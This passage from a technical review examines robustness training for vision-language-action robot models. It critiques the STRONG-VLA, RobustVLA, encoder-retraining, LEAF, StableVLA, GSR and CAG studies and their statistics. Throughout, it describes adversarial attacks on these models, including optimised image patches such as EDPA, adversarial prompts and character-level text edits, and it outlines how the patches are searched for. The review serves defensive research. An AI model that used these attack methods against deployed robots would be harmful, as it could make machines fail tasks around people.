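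These estimates treat all attempts as independent, which is probably wrong. Xie and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so the same 400 combinations of task and starting position may recur under every perturbation. In the extreme case, if every attempt that failed under one perturbation failed under all of them, there would be only 400 independent attempts, and each standard error would be above three points. But testing both models on the same tasks removes some noise from the comparison. Results for individual attempts would show which effect is larger.

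The calculation also ignores differences between training runs. Training the same model with different random seeds gives different weights and often different success rates. Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a gain of two or three points could reflect one lucky run. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), which proposes a different fine-tuning method, includes significance tests over several seeds, so repeated runs are feasible for VLA models.

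### The final stage also lowers the learning rate

The final stage contains no perturbed inputs, yet it raises success on perturbed ones, from 60.29% to 68.14% on seen text and from 45.00% to 51.25% on seen images. Xie and colleagues explain that the first stage makes the model too insensitive to fine detail, and that clean data restores this sensitivity. This is plausible, because a model that is better at the task overall should also complete it more often under a mild perturbation.

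But the final stage changes more than the data. The first stage runs for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, and the final one for 8,000 steps at $5\times10^{-5}$. (According to the caption of the table that lists these settings, only the data differs between the two stages.) The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. At a high rate, the weights can keep overshooting a good solution, so lowering the rate near the end of training often improves a model whatever data it trains on.

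Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from the lower learning rate. One could test this by running the last 8,000 steps at that rate on the perturbed inputs from the first stage. If success rose just as much, the clean data would not be the reason.

The same problem affects the comparison with joint training. Xie and colleagues don't report the number of steps or the learning-rate schedule for the jointly trained model. If that model stayed at the higher rate throughout, STRONG-VLA had an advantage unrelated to separating clean from perturbed inputs.

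### Do clean and perturbed inputs pull the weights in opposite directions?

Xie and colleagues argue that training on clean and perturbed inputs together produces conflicting gradients. Fine visual and verbal detail helps a model on clean inputs, but on perturbed inputs that detail may be corrupted, so the model does better to ignore it. If the two kinds of input require opposite changes to the weights, mixing them would slow training or leave the model with a poor compromise.

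One can check for such a conflict by computing the gradient of the loss on clean inputs, $g_c$, and on perturbed inputs, $g_p$, and comparing their directions:

$$\cos(g_c,g_p)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_p}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ on perturbed inputs moves the weights by $-\eta g_p$, which changes the clean loss by about $-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_p$. If the cosine between the two gradients is positive, the clean loss falls, so learning from perturbed inputs also helps on clean ones. The two objectives conflict only if the cosine is negative.

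Xie and colleagues infer the conflict from their ablation, in which joint training scored lower than STRONG-VLA. But differences in learning rate, training length or the difficulty of the perturbations could also explain that result. The staged version without the curriculum scored even lower than joint training, although it also ends with the clean stage that is supposed to resolve the conflict.

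Even if the average cosine is positive, the gradients could still conflict for some perturbations, such as those that hide the target object. The cosine can also change during training. Once a model fits its data closely, the remaining gradients are small and may mostly reflect quirks of the examples used to compute them, so a low cosine late in training may mean little. A more direct test would apply updates from perturbed examples throughout joint training and measure how each update changes the loss on clean examples.

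The final loss on clean inputs would be limited evidence too. A low value shows that the network can reproduce the demonstrated actions, and that training on perturbed inputs didn't prevent this. It doesn't show that the robot will succeed, because the loss is computed on images from the demonstrations, and a robot that has made an error sees different ones. It also doesn't show that the separation helped, because a long training run that ends at a low learning rate can reduce the loss even when all inputs are mixed.

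### The comparison with RobustVLA

RobustVLA, the joint-training method that uses a bandit rule to choose its perturbations, is a stronger baseline than a simple mixture. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on five perturbations. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Perturbation | OpenVLA, untreated | OpenVLA, RobustVLA | OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA | π0, untreated | π0, RobustVLA | π0, STRONG-VLA |
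|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 31.0 | 38.1 | 69.3 | 61.7 | 69.5 | 93.3 |
| Gaussian image noise | 0.8 | 60.9 | 1.0 | 51.4 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| Image rotation | 22.3 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Image shift | 42.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 74.6 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 49.3 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 88.3 |

STRONG-VLA has the higher success rate in eight of the ten comparisons, although two of its leads on π0 are only 0.1 and 0.3 points. On average over the five perturbations, RobustVLA is ahead by 2.4 points on OpenVLA, and STRONG-VLA is ahead by 4.0 points on π0. The π0 lead depends on colour jitter, since RobustVLA would be ahead by 1.0 point on average over the other four perturbations.

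The largest difference is under Gaussian noise on OpenVLA, where RobustVLA reaches 60.9% and STRONG-VLA 1.0%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to RobustVLA's training with stronger noise, while their own method concentrates on disturbances they consider more realistic. This fits the results of their main test, where the Gaussian noise is milder and STRONG-VLA's version of OpenVLA succeeds in 65.0% of attempts. But the untreated model succeeds in 65.5%, so training on this kind of noise brought no measurable benefit there. The explanation also does not explain why STRONG-VLA reaches 81.3% under the stronger noise on π0.

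A more basic problem with the comparison is that Xie and colleagues probably copied some of their results from Guo and colleagues. They say that they tested all methods on identical tasks with matched settings, but all 30 of their figures for the untreated models, RobustVLA and BYOVLA (the method that edits camera images) match the earlier published figures to one decimal place. New tests would almost certainly have produced at least a few different numbers.

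The comparison may set STRONG-VLA's results from one laboratory against baselines from another. The two groups didn't start from equally good models. Without robustness training, π0 succeeds on clean inputs in 96.0% of attempts in Guo and colleagues' tests and 89.75% in Xie and colleagues' tests. The prompts also differ. Guo and colleagues' example instruction contains both a distracting remark and typing errors, while Xie and colleagues list only a remark followed by the original instruction, which is probably easier.

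The colour-jitter result needs particular care because the gap between the models differs greatly between two tests. In the main test by Xie and colleagues, untreated OpenVLA scores 66.5% under jitter and STRONG-VLA scores 68.25%. In the comparison with RobustVLA, untreated OpenVLA drops to 31.0% while STRONG-VLA stays at 69.3%. The second test may use much stronger jitter that STRONG-VLA fully withstands, or the two groups may have implemented jitter differently. Testing untreated OpenVLA with the code used for STRONG-VLA would show which is true.

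Even with reliable numbers, this comparison couldn't show whether separation helps, because the methods also use different perturbations, losses and amounts of computation. STRONG-VLA trains for 58,000 steps and RobustVLA for 30,000, but each RobustVLA step requires several passes through the network.

A better mixture of perturbations in joint training might well close STRONG-VLA's 1.4-point lead over it on OpenVLA. Xie and colleagues describe their joint baseline only as "mixed perturbations", and ablations by Guo and colleagues suggest that the choice of joint method can matter a lot. On π0, Guo and colleagues' full joint method beat a random mixture by an average of 14.8 points under disturbances. That is about ten times STRONG-VLA's lead, though the models and disturbances differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

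### Training runs that would isolate the separation

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between STRONG-VLA and joint training. The finding by Xiao and colleagues that π0.5 gained more from training on combined disturbances than on single ones is related, but it compares different training data, not different orders of the same data. Several further training runs would help to identify where STRONG-VLA's advantage comes from:

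| Training run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images first, then text, then clean data | Whether text has to come first |
| Perturbed text only, or perturbed images only, then clean data | Whether both kinds of perturbed training are needed |
| Joint training, then clean data at the lower learning rate | Whether the final stage accounts for the gain |
| Joint training with gradually harder perturbations | Whether the curriculum works without stages |
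| Joint training for as many steps as STRONG-VLA | Whether longer training accounts for the gain |
| Clean data only, for as many steps as STRONG-VLA | How much extra training helps without any perturbations |

Xie and colleagues train on text first because the instruction defines the task, and they expect a model that reads instructions reliably to learn more easily from perturbed images. There is also a case for the opposite order, because networks tend to forget earlier training and should best retain whatever comes just before the clean stage. STRONG-VLA trains on images at that point, but it gains much less on images than on text. Forgetting is therefore not the main limit on its performance, although reversing the order could still change the result.

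The runs with only one kind of perturbation matter because about four fifths of STRONG-VLA's total gain over untreated OpenVLA comes from the 12 text perturbations. If training on text perturbations alone and then on clean data did nearly as well, the training on perturbed images would use a lot of computation for little benefit. These runs would also show whether training on one kind of perturbation helps or harms robustness to the other.

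The most important of these controls is joint training followed by a short stage of clean data. If it matched STRONG-VLA, the clean stage would be useful, but there would be no reason to separate text from images beforehand. If STRONG-VLA still did better with the same curriculum, learning rates and number of steps, the separation would be the likely cause.

Each run would need repeating with several seeds. Suppose, for illustration, that average success on seen text varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between methods would be about 0.9 points, small enough to detect a true gain of 2.57 points.

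## Can the image encoder and the text encoder be made robust one at a time?

STRONG-VLA and RobustVLA both train weights that handle images and words together, whereas separating training by component means retraining only one part of the model. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenVLA's image encoder. This raised average success under their optimised patches from 0% to 34.2% and lowered success without patches by 1.5 percentage points. The instruction is harder to protect this way because OpenVLA has no separate text encoder.

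### Matching the original encoder's output

Let $E_0$ be OpenVLA's original image encoder, which stays fixed as a reference, and $E$ the copy that training changes. Pasting a patch $\delta$ into a clean image $v$ gives the image $v\oplus\delta$. Xu and colleagues minimise the average over the training images of

$$\alpha\,\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|^2,\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

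The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. The second pulls the embeddings of patched images towards them.

As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the original encoder outputs (2.0, 1.0) for the clean image.

| | Output for clean image | Output for patched image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 3.0) | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6.25 = 3.125 |
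| After retraining | (1.9, 1.1) | (1.7, 1.4) | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.135 |

The fixed reference matters because if the loss only compared the new encoder's two outputs with each other, an encoder that gave the same output for every image would have zero loss but be useless.

The loss contains no action, and the instruction is used only in the search for patches, so this training needs images and instructions but no demonstrated movements. Llama 2 can stay unchanged because it still receives roughly the embeddings it learned to use. But the loss treats every change in an embedding alike, whether or not it affects the robot's movement. A small remaining difference could still change which action token the model chooses.

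This approach suits noise and patches better than a moved camera. To match the embeddings of the old view, the encoder would have to infer what the scene looked like from the old position. A patch that covers the target object causes a similar problem, because the loss then trains the encoder to match the embeddings of an object that isn't visible in its input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder.

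### A patch that disrupts the image embeddings

The patches come from the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). Each is a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of OpenVLA's input image, and the same patch has to work on many images. EDPA searches for a patch that pushes the image embeddings away from their clean values and changes how similar they are to the embeddings of the instruction's words. The second objective closely resembles the misalignment attack in VLA-Fool, except that EDPA leaves the words unchanged.

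The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the patch draws the words' attention away from the robot arm and the objects. Patches made for OpenVLA before its fine-tuning on LIBERO still reduced the fine-tuned models' average success rate from 74.7% to about 25%, so the attacker doesn't need the exact model being attacked.

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 resisted the patches better than OpenVLA did, although each of their two cameras had its own patch. Average success fell from 97.2% to 35.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85.4% to 53.9% for π0. Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's encoder because OpenVLA was the weakest of the three.

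Each step of their retraining first adjusts the patch to do more damage and then updates the encoder to resist it. Every 1,000 steps, the patch starts again from random pixels so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. The training runs for 50,000 steps with 16 images each.

The table gives success rates in percent. UADA and UPA are older attacks that use the whole OpenVLA model to push its actions away from the correct ones.

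| Image | Average before | Average after | Spatial after | Object after | Goal after | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.7 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 51.0 |
| Random-noise patch | 53.3 | 72.9 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 49.8 |
| EDPA patch | 0.0 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| UADA patch | 2.6 | 21.7 | 34.6 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| UPA patch | 2.6 | 38.6 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 31.7 | 13.3 |

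After retraining, a random-noise patch makes almost no difference, but optimised patches still cause most attempts to fail, especially on the Long suite. On Spatial, the model succeeds about three quarters as often with the EDPA patch as without it, but on Long it succeeds only a sixth as often. The remaining errors have more time to accumulate in longer tasks.

The small average loss on clean inputs combines larger losses and gains. Success fell by 5.3 points on Object and 3.8 on Spatial but rose by 4.1 on Goal. Each rate comes from 1,500 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference on Object is about 1.3 points, so the loss there is probably not due to chance.

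Success is higher under UPA patches, which the encoder never saw in training, than under EDPA patches. The protection may carry over to other attacks, or the UPA patches may have been made for the original encoder and work less well against the retrained one. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches after retraining.

### Retests with new patches and a physical arm

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same encoder training to OpenVLA-OFT and attacked both cameras, this time also with patches made for the retrained model. With patches made for the untreated model, the retrained model succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on Goal and 85.2% on Long. With the new patches, it succeeded in 85.4% and 43.8%. These rates are still well above the untreated model's 22.2% and 10.0%, but about half of the apparent protection on Long disappeared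 with the new patches.

The choice of attack matters even more, because the retrained encoder had learned to resist only one way of making patches. Against a patch attack that targets the model's attention, OpenVLA with this encoder succeeded in 2.8% of attempts on Goal and 1.0% on Long.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also report higher success for OpenVLA under EDPA patches than the original study did (60.4% versus 26.1% on Goal, and 27.6% versus 8.8% on Long). They made these patches for the untreated model. If Xu and colleagues made theirs for the retrained model, that could explain part of the gap.

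An advantage of changing only the encoder is that the change can be reused, though only in a model whose encoder started from the same weights. After training on Spatial, Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted the encoder's old weights from its new ones and added the difference to the encoder of the Goal model. Without adversarial training on Goal, success under patches in both cameras rose from 22.2% to 87.2%, again with patches made for the untreated model. Success without patches fell from 97.2% to 93.0%.

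On a physical arm controlled by π0, printed patches reduced average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. Retraining the encoder raised it to 48.5%. Each task had 100 trials per condition, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The success rate without patches is available only for the original model, so how much retraining reduces it, if at all, is unknown.

Some defences avoid retraining altogether. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, for instance, locate and edit out patches while the robot is running.

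### Making CLIP's text encoder robust

Before these robot studies, researchers had made the image encoder robust in CLIP, a vision-language model with separate image and text encoders. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

TeCoA, an early method, trains CLIP's image encoder to pick the right caption for attacked images. FARE instead trains the encoder to keep its embeddings close to the original ones, as in the second term of the loss above. This makes the encoder easier to put back into a larger model. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that TeCoA does better on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and FARE does better on other image datasets.

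Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE's idea to text. Their method, LEAF, trains a text encoder $f$ so that even the worst permitted edit $S'$ of a sentence $S$ stays close to the original encoder's embedding $f_0(S)$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{S}\;\max_{S'\,:\,d(S,S')\le k}\big\|f_0(S)-f(S')\big\|^2.$$

The distance $d$ counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced, and in training $k=1$. Trying every edit would take too long, so LEAF picks 50 random positions, replaces the character at each with a space, and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of an earlier attack, and gives almost the same robustness.

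Changing a single character can change a sentence's meaning, as when "cup" becomes "cap". During training, LEAF therefore rejects edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, accuracy on clean images fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for the same robust image encoder paired with the standard text encoder. CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text, so changing the text encoder can lower classification accuracy even when the text is unperturbed.

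The image and text encoders are trained separately, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested all four pairings of standard and robust encoders. The table shows accuracies in percent for one size of CLIP. Image attacks shift each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, and text attacks change one character in a news item that the model must sort by topic.

| Robust encoders | Images, clean | Images, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
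|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each robust encoder protects its own input but does almost nothing for the other. Used together, they keep nearly all of both gains but lose 3.8 points on clean images. Training with a full search for harmful edits raised accuracy on attacked news text by 18.7 points, while training on one random edit per sentence raised it by only 9.9.

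These tests attack one input at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues warn that an attack optimised over the image and the text together might still succeed, but they did not test one. Suppose the right picture for a search query beats a wrong one by 0.08 in similarity, and with robust encoders an attack on either input can reduce that lead by at most 0.05. Neither attack alone changes the result, but if their effects add up, the two together can reduce the lead by 0.10, which is enough for the wrong picture to win.

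### OpenVLA has no text encoder to retrain

LEAF can't simply replace a part of OpenVLA, because the instruction's tokens go straight into the language model, as *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes. The only step in between is a table lookup that gives each token a fixed embedding.

Retraining this table wouldn't help much with typing errors. A misspelled "bowl" may split into several unfamiliar tokens, and the model looks up each one separately. The intended word can be identified only in later layers, which also process the image, so training those layers on garbled instructions would no longer keep the training separate by component.

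A VLA model that encoded the whole instruction before combining it with the image could use a method like LEAF. However, LEAF's tests cover only changes to a few characters, not the synonyms and indirect requests that cause many failures in LIBERO-Para. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out token-level edits because these can change the text's meaning.

### Robust encoders in a larger model

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tests how much a robust image encoder protects a complete model. It uses LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures and has the same three parts as OpenVLA. FARE fine-tunes an existing CLIP encoder on ImageNet. The main alternative, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size but was trained on attacked images throughout, with a much larger collection of pictures and captions from the web.

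The table shows averages for two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. Caption scores measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. Question-answering scores are accuracy in percent. The attack is the strongest of those tested and shifts each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. In the rows marked "adversarial training", the projector and the language model were also trained on attacked images while the encoder stayed fixed.

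| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Standard CLIP, adversarial training | 54.8 | near 0 | 36.5 | near 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

(The 92.1 comes from the paper's text. The detailed results for the two captioning datasets average 88.8, so the cost on clean images may be larger than it appears.)

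AdvXLCLIP-L performs better than FARE both with and without an attack. Malik and colleagues attribute this to FARE having to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, which they believe limits its robustness. OpenVLA's retrained encoder would have the same limit, because its loss has the same requirement. But AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE also trained on very different amounts of data. Another encoder, trained adversarially on ImageNet without having to match CLIP, scored only 7.3 on attacked captions, less than FARE, so dropping the requirement is not enough without suitable training data.

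Training the rest of the model on attacked images helps only if the encoder is already robust. With standard CLIP, this training roughly halved caption scores on clean images and gave no protection. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it added 4.3 points to accuracy on attacked questions. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score on attacked images from 43.5 to 35.1. The best order was to make the encoder robust first, freeze it, and then adapt the other parts, which separates training by both component and stage.

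It is unclear whether a VLA model without a robust encoder would fare as badly as LLaVA did. RobustVLA also trained π0 on optimised image noise of up to 8 levels, and clean success hardly changed. One difference is that RobustVLA includes clean inputs in every training step, while Malik and colleagues' adversarial loss contains only attacked images. However, Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on corruptions, so their results don't show whether it withstands optimised image attacks.

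An encoder that keeps embeddings close to their clean values may not be enough to make the whole model robust. In LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial training, Malik and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the image features of clean and attacked pictures, yet the strongest attack cut the caption score by more than half. A few badly disturbed features could explain the drop, since the similarity is an average, or the language model could be very sensitive to small changes. In either case, a low encoder loss can't replace measuring how often the robot completes its task.

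### What robots would need from a robust encoder

Robots depend on fine spatial detail, and LLaVA's results suggest that making an image encoder robust can remove some of it. On a dataset of questions about text within pictures, clean accuracy falls from 42.9% with standard CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Reading small print and locating a handle are different tasks, but both require detail that an encoder may discard along with the noise.

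None of these studies uses a large-scale adversarially trained encoder such as AdvXLCLIP-L in a vision-language-action model. OpenVLA's image encoder combines SigLIP and DINOv2, so if such an encoder replaced it, the projector and language model would have to adapt, probably through further training on robot demonstrations. A fair comparison would give the same extra training to the model with its original encoder.

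The studies also don't show how well a VLA model with a protected encoder performs when someone perturbs both the image and the instruction. The robot tests of encoder retraining used patches and unchanged instructions, while LEAF's tests involved no robot. One could start by adding garbled instructions to the patch tests for the retrained OpenVLA, then search for the most harmful combination of patch and wording.

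## Can image and instruction reach the action by separate routes?

Retraining an encoder changes how one input enters the model but not the paths from either input to the action. Some methods change those paths instead. Giving VLA-Adapter, a model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language backbone, a separate text encoder and removing the instruction from its old path raised success on paraphrased instructions from 46.82% to 70.94%. Adding the encoder while keeping the old path raised success only to 47.31%.

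None of these methods keeps image and instruction apart all the way to the action, because the robot's task depends on combining them.

### Why the routes have to meet

Suppose the soup is on the left and the butter on the right in one scene, and the other way round in a second scene. Write a movement to the left as −1 and to the right as +1. If the image $o$ and the instruction $l$ contributed to the action separately, the action would be a sum $f(o)+g(l)$. In the first scene, asking for butter instead of soup must change the action from −1 to +1, so

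$$g(\text{butter})-g(\text{soup})=2.$$

In the second scene, the same difference must equal −2. No choice of $f$ and $g$ satisfies both, so a model that handles both scenes needs some step where the effect of a word depends on the picture.

If the training data contain only the first scene, as with most LIBERO demonstrations, the sum works perfectly and the model never has to learn that step. The useful question is therefore where the model should combine image and instruction, and how it should process each before that.

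### Two streams for the image

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the projector, which sits between the image encoder and the language model. They suspected this part because the image features in VLA-Adapter deteriorated sharply there when the input was noisy. Their replacement has two streams, but both carry image information. The instruction joins only afterwards, so the two streams do not separate image from instruction.

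The encoder describes each image patch by a list of numbers. Let $X$ be the table with one row per patch and one column per position in the list, called a channel. The first stream is an ordinary small network (MLP), which preserves fine spatial detail. The second stream splits the channels into groups and processes each group as follows:

$$G=(XW)^{\top}X,\qquad A=\sigma(\tau G),\qquad Z_{\text{filter}}=VA.$$

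$W$ and $\tau$ are learned. An entry of $G$ is large when two channels tend to be strong at the same patches. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry into a weight between 0 and 1, and the output mixes a transformed copy $V$ of the features according to these weights. Channels that vary together, as they might across the patches of one object, support each other, while random noise should get less weight. The projector then adds the two streams:

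$$Z=\text{MLP}(X)+\tanh(\lambda)\,Z_{\text{filter}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, the filtered stream enters at about 29% of its strength. Fu and colleagues also switched off the first stream at random during training on most tasks, so that the model learned to use the second stream.

They argue that an unrelated noise channel gets a weight close to zero, but the published formula gives it 0.5, because $\sigma(0)=0.5$. Their derivation subtracts a learned threshold inside $\sigma$, which could bring the weight near zero, but the module's formula omits that threshold. As printed, the filter weakens unrelated channels relative to related ones without removing them.

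Fu and colleagues tested up to 19 kinds of image corruption, none of which they used in training. The table gives LIBERO success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. Severity runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6 | 86.0 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2 | 76.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
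| StableVLA | 96.7 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 67.4 |

StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with the new projector. Its success rate, averaged over the three severities, is 20.6 percentage points higher than VLA-Adapter's. Fu and colleagues report this gain as a 35.2% improvement, relative to VLA-Adapter's rate. Performance on clean inputs hardly changes. Under the most severe Gaussian blur, however, StableVLA succeeds in only 2.4% of attempts on the Object suite.

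"No extra data" means no corrupted images and no additional demonstrations. Fu and colleagues did first train the new projector on a general dataset of images and text so that it would work with the language model. For the LIBERO comparison, they downloaded the published VLA-Adapter weights instead of training the old projector with the same procedure, so some of the gain could come from differences in training.

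They did retrain VLA-Adapter for CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks, and the gain there was much smaller. Averaged over the same severities, StableVLA completed 2.13 tasks per chain and VLA-Adapter completed 1.96, but StableVLA did worse under frost. CALVIN also tests the robot in an unfamiliar environment, so the fairer baseline may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

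Removing the MLP stream lowered average success on corrupted LIBERO images by only 3.1 points, but on CALVIN with clean images it lowered the number of completed tasks from 4.17 to 1.64. The filter evidently discards detail that the robot sometimes needs.

Fu and colleagues compared the models on four tasks with a physical two-armed robot. They disturbed the camera images with digital noise and blur, and by putting oil on the lens or a plastic cover over it. StableVLA's success rate fell by an average of 16 points, compared with 36 for VLA-Adapter and 34 for π0.5. But π0.5 had higher success rates on clean images, and it still averaged about 48% under these disturbances, against 44% for StableVLA and 21% for VLA-Adapter. The new projector clearly helps VLA-Adapter, but these results give no reason to choose StableVLA over π0.5 for a robot whose camera may get dirty.

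### An instruction code computed without the image

VLA-Adapter normally passes the image and the instruction together through its language model, Qwen, and a separate action module turns the results into movement. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Zhaokai Yin and Zhipeng Zhang, traces VLA-Adapter's failures on paraphrased instructions to the information passed between Qwen and the action module.

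Yin and Zhang ran the model with an instruction and its paraphrase in the same situation. Just before the last block of the action module, they replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the original wording, which raised success from 60% to 96%. They also gave Qwen a fixed dummy picture while the action module still received the real image features through another path. This raised success on LIBERO-Para, the benchmark of paraphrased instructions, from 46.82% to 61.58%. So part of the failure on paraphrases comes from Qwen processing changing images and unfamiliar wording together.

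Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), works like this in VLA-Adapter:

1. T5, a language model trained on text alone, converts the instruction into a sequence of embeddings. Its weights stay frozen, and it never receives an image.
2. Qwen receives the real image but always the same sentence, "perform the task", so its output no longer depends on the request.
3. In each of the action module's 24 blocks, a separate attention step brings in the T5 embeddings alongside the image features and the robot's state.
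4. The action module learns from scratch on LIBERO's ordinary Goal demonstrations, with no paraphrases.

This keeps the routes separate until they meet in the action module. The table shows success rates in percent for three models. "Both" means the model receives the instruction through its old path and through T5.

| Model | Path of the instruction | Original wording | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
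| VLA-Adapter | Old | 98.2 | 46.82 |
| VLA-Adapter | Both | 97.0 | 47.31 |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 only | 98.0 | 70.94 |
| SmolVLA | Old | 72.0 | 4.47 |
| SmolVLA | Both | 76.0 | 13.49 |
| SmolVLA | T5 only | 78.0 | 49.12 |
| π0.5 | Old | 93.0 | 73.60 |
| π0.5 | Both | 91.0 | 75.59 |

To find out why adding T5 alone does so little for VLA-Adapter, Yin and Zhang gave the two paths conflicting instructions. Success fell from 47.31% to 5.11% when the old path got the wrong instruction and T5 got the right one, but only to 44.0% when the instructions were swapped. The model had learned to rely on the old path and nearly ignore T5, probably because both paths carried the same familiar sentences during training and nothing rewarded the model for using the one that handles paraphrases better.

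In π0.5, the old path already handles paraphrases fairly well, so Yin and Zhang kept it, which means this version doesn't really separate the routes. The gain is only 2.0 points, and each result comes from a single training run. Training for twice as long raised success on the original wording to 96.0% but left paraphrase success at 75.76%.

In a control experiment, Yin and Zhang report that adding parameters without a language model, or using Qwen in place of T5, left VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Para at exactly 46.82%. Three different models would each have had to succeed in 1,916 of 4,092 attempts, which is very unlikely, so this result needs checking. Their smaller test, with 100 attempts per wording, does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion, since only T5 raised paraphrase success, from 56% to 75%.

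A trial on a physical robot adds little evidence because the unmodified VLA-Adapter had not learned the tasks. It failed every attempt, even with the original wording, so the trial can't show how much GSR protects a working robot from rewording. GSR succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original wording and 40% with paraphrases. Its successes with the original wording all came from three of the six tasks, where it succeeded in all five attempts.

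### Amplifying the instruction's effect

The two remaining methods that act on routes leave the trained model alone and change how it generates each movement. Fang and colleagues, who found that models often carry out a scene's usual task whatever the instruction, proposed Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). The model predicts one chunk of actions with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The robot carries out

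$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger $\omega$ amplifies the difference the instruction makes. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image.

Suppose the usual target, the soup, is on the right and the requested butter is on the left. Without an instruction, the model would move the arm 4 cm to the right. The request for butter reduces this to 1 cm, which still takes the arm towards the soup. With $\omega=1.5$, the movement becomes $4+1.5\times(1-4)=-0.5$, or half a centimetre to the left.

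If each prediction is the centre of a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, the formula gives the centre of the distribution proportional to $P(a\mid o)\,P(l\mid a,o)^{\omega}$, in which the instruction's evidence counts $\omega$ times. Suppose again that the image favours soup by 99 to 1, while the instruction favours butter by 50 to 1. Raising 50 to the power 1.5 gives about 354, so the combined odds favour butter by roughly 3.6 to 1 instead of favouring soup. Real movements don't always fit these assumptions. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, extrapolating from one path to the other may produce a movement that works on neither side.

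Fang and colleagues obtained the instruction-free prediction in two ways. The training-free version runs the same model without the instruction. The other fine-tunes a second model to act from images alone. The table shows averages, in percent, over LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of new requests in familiar scenes.

| Model | Touches requested object: unguided | Training-free | Second model | Completes requested task: unguided | Training-free | Second model |
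|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 37.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 |

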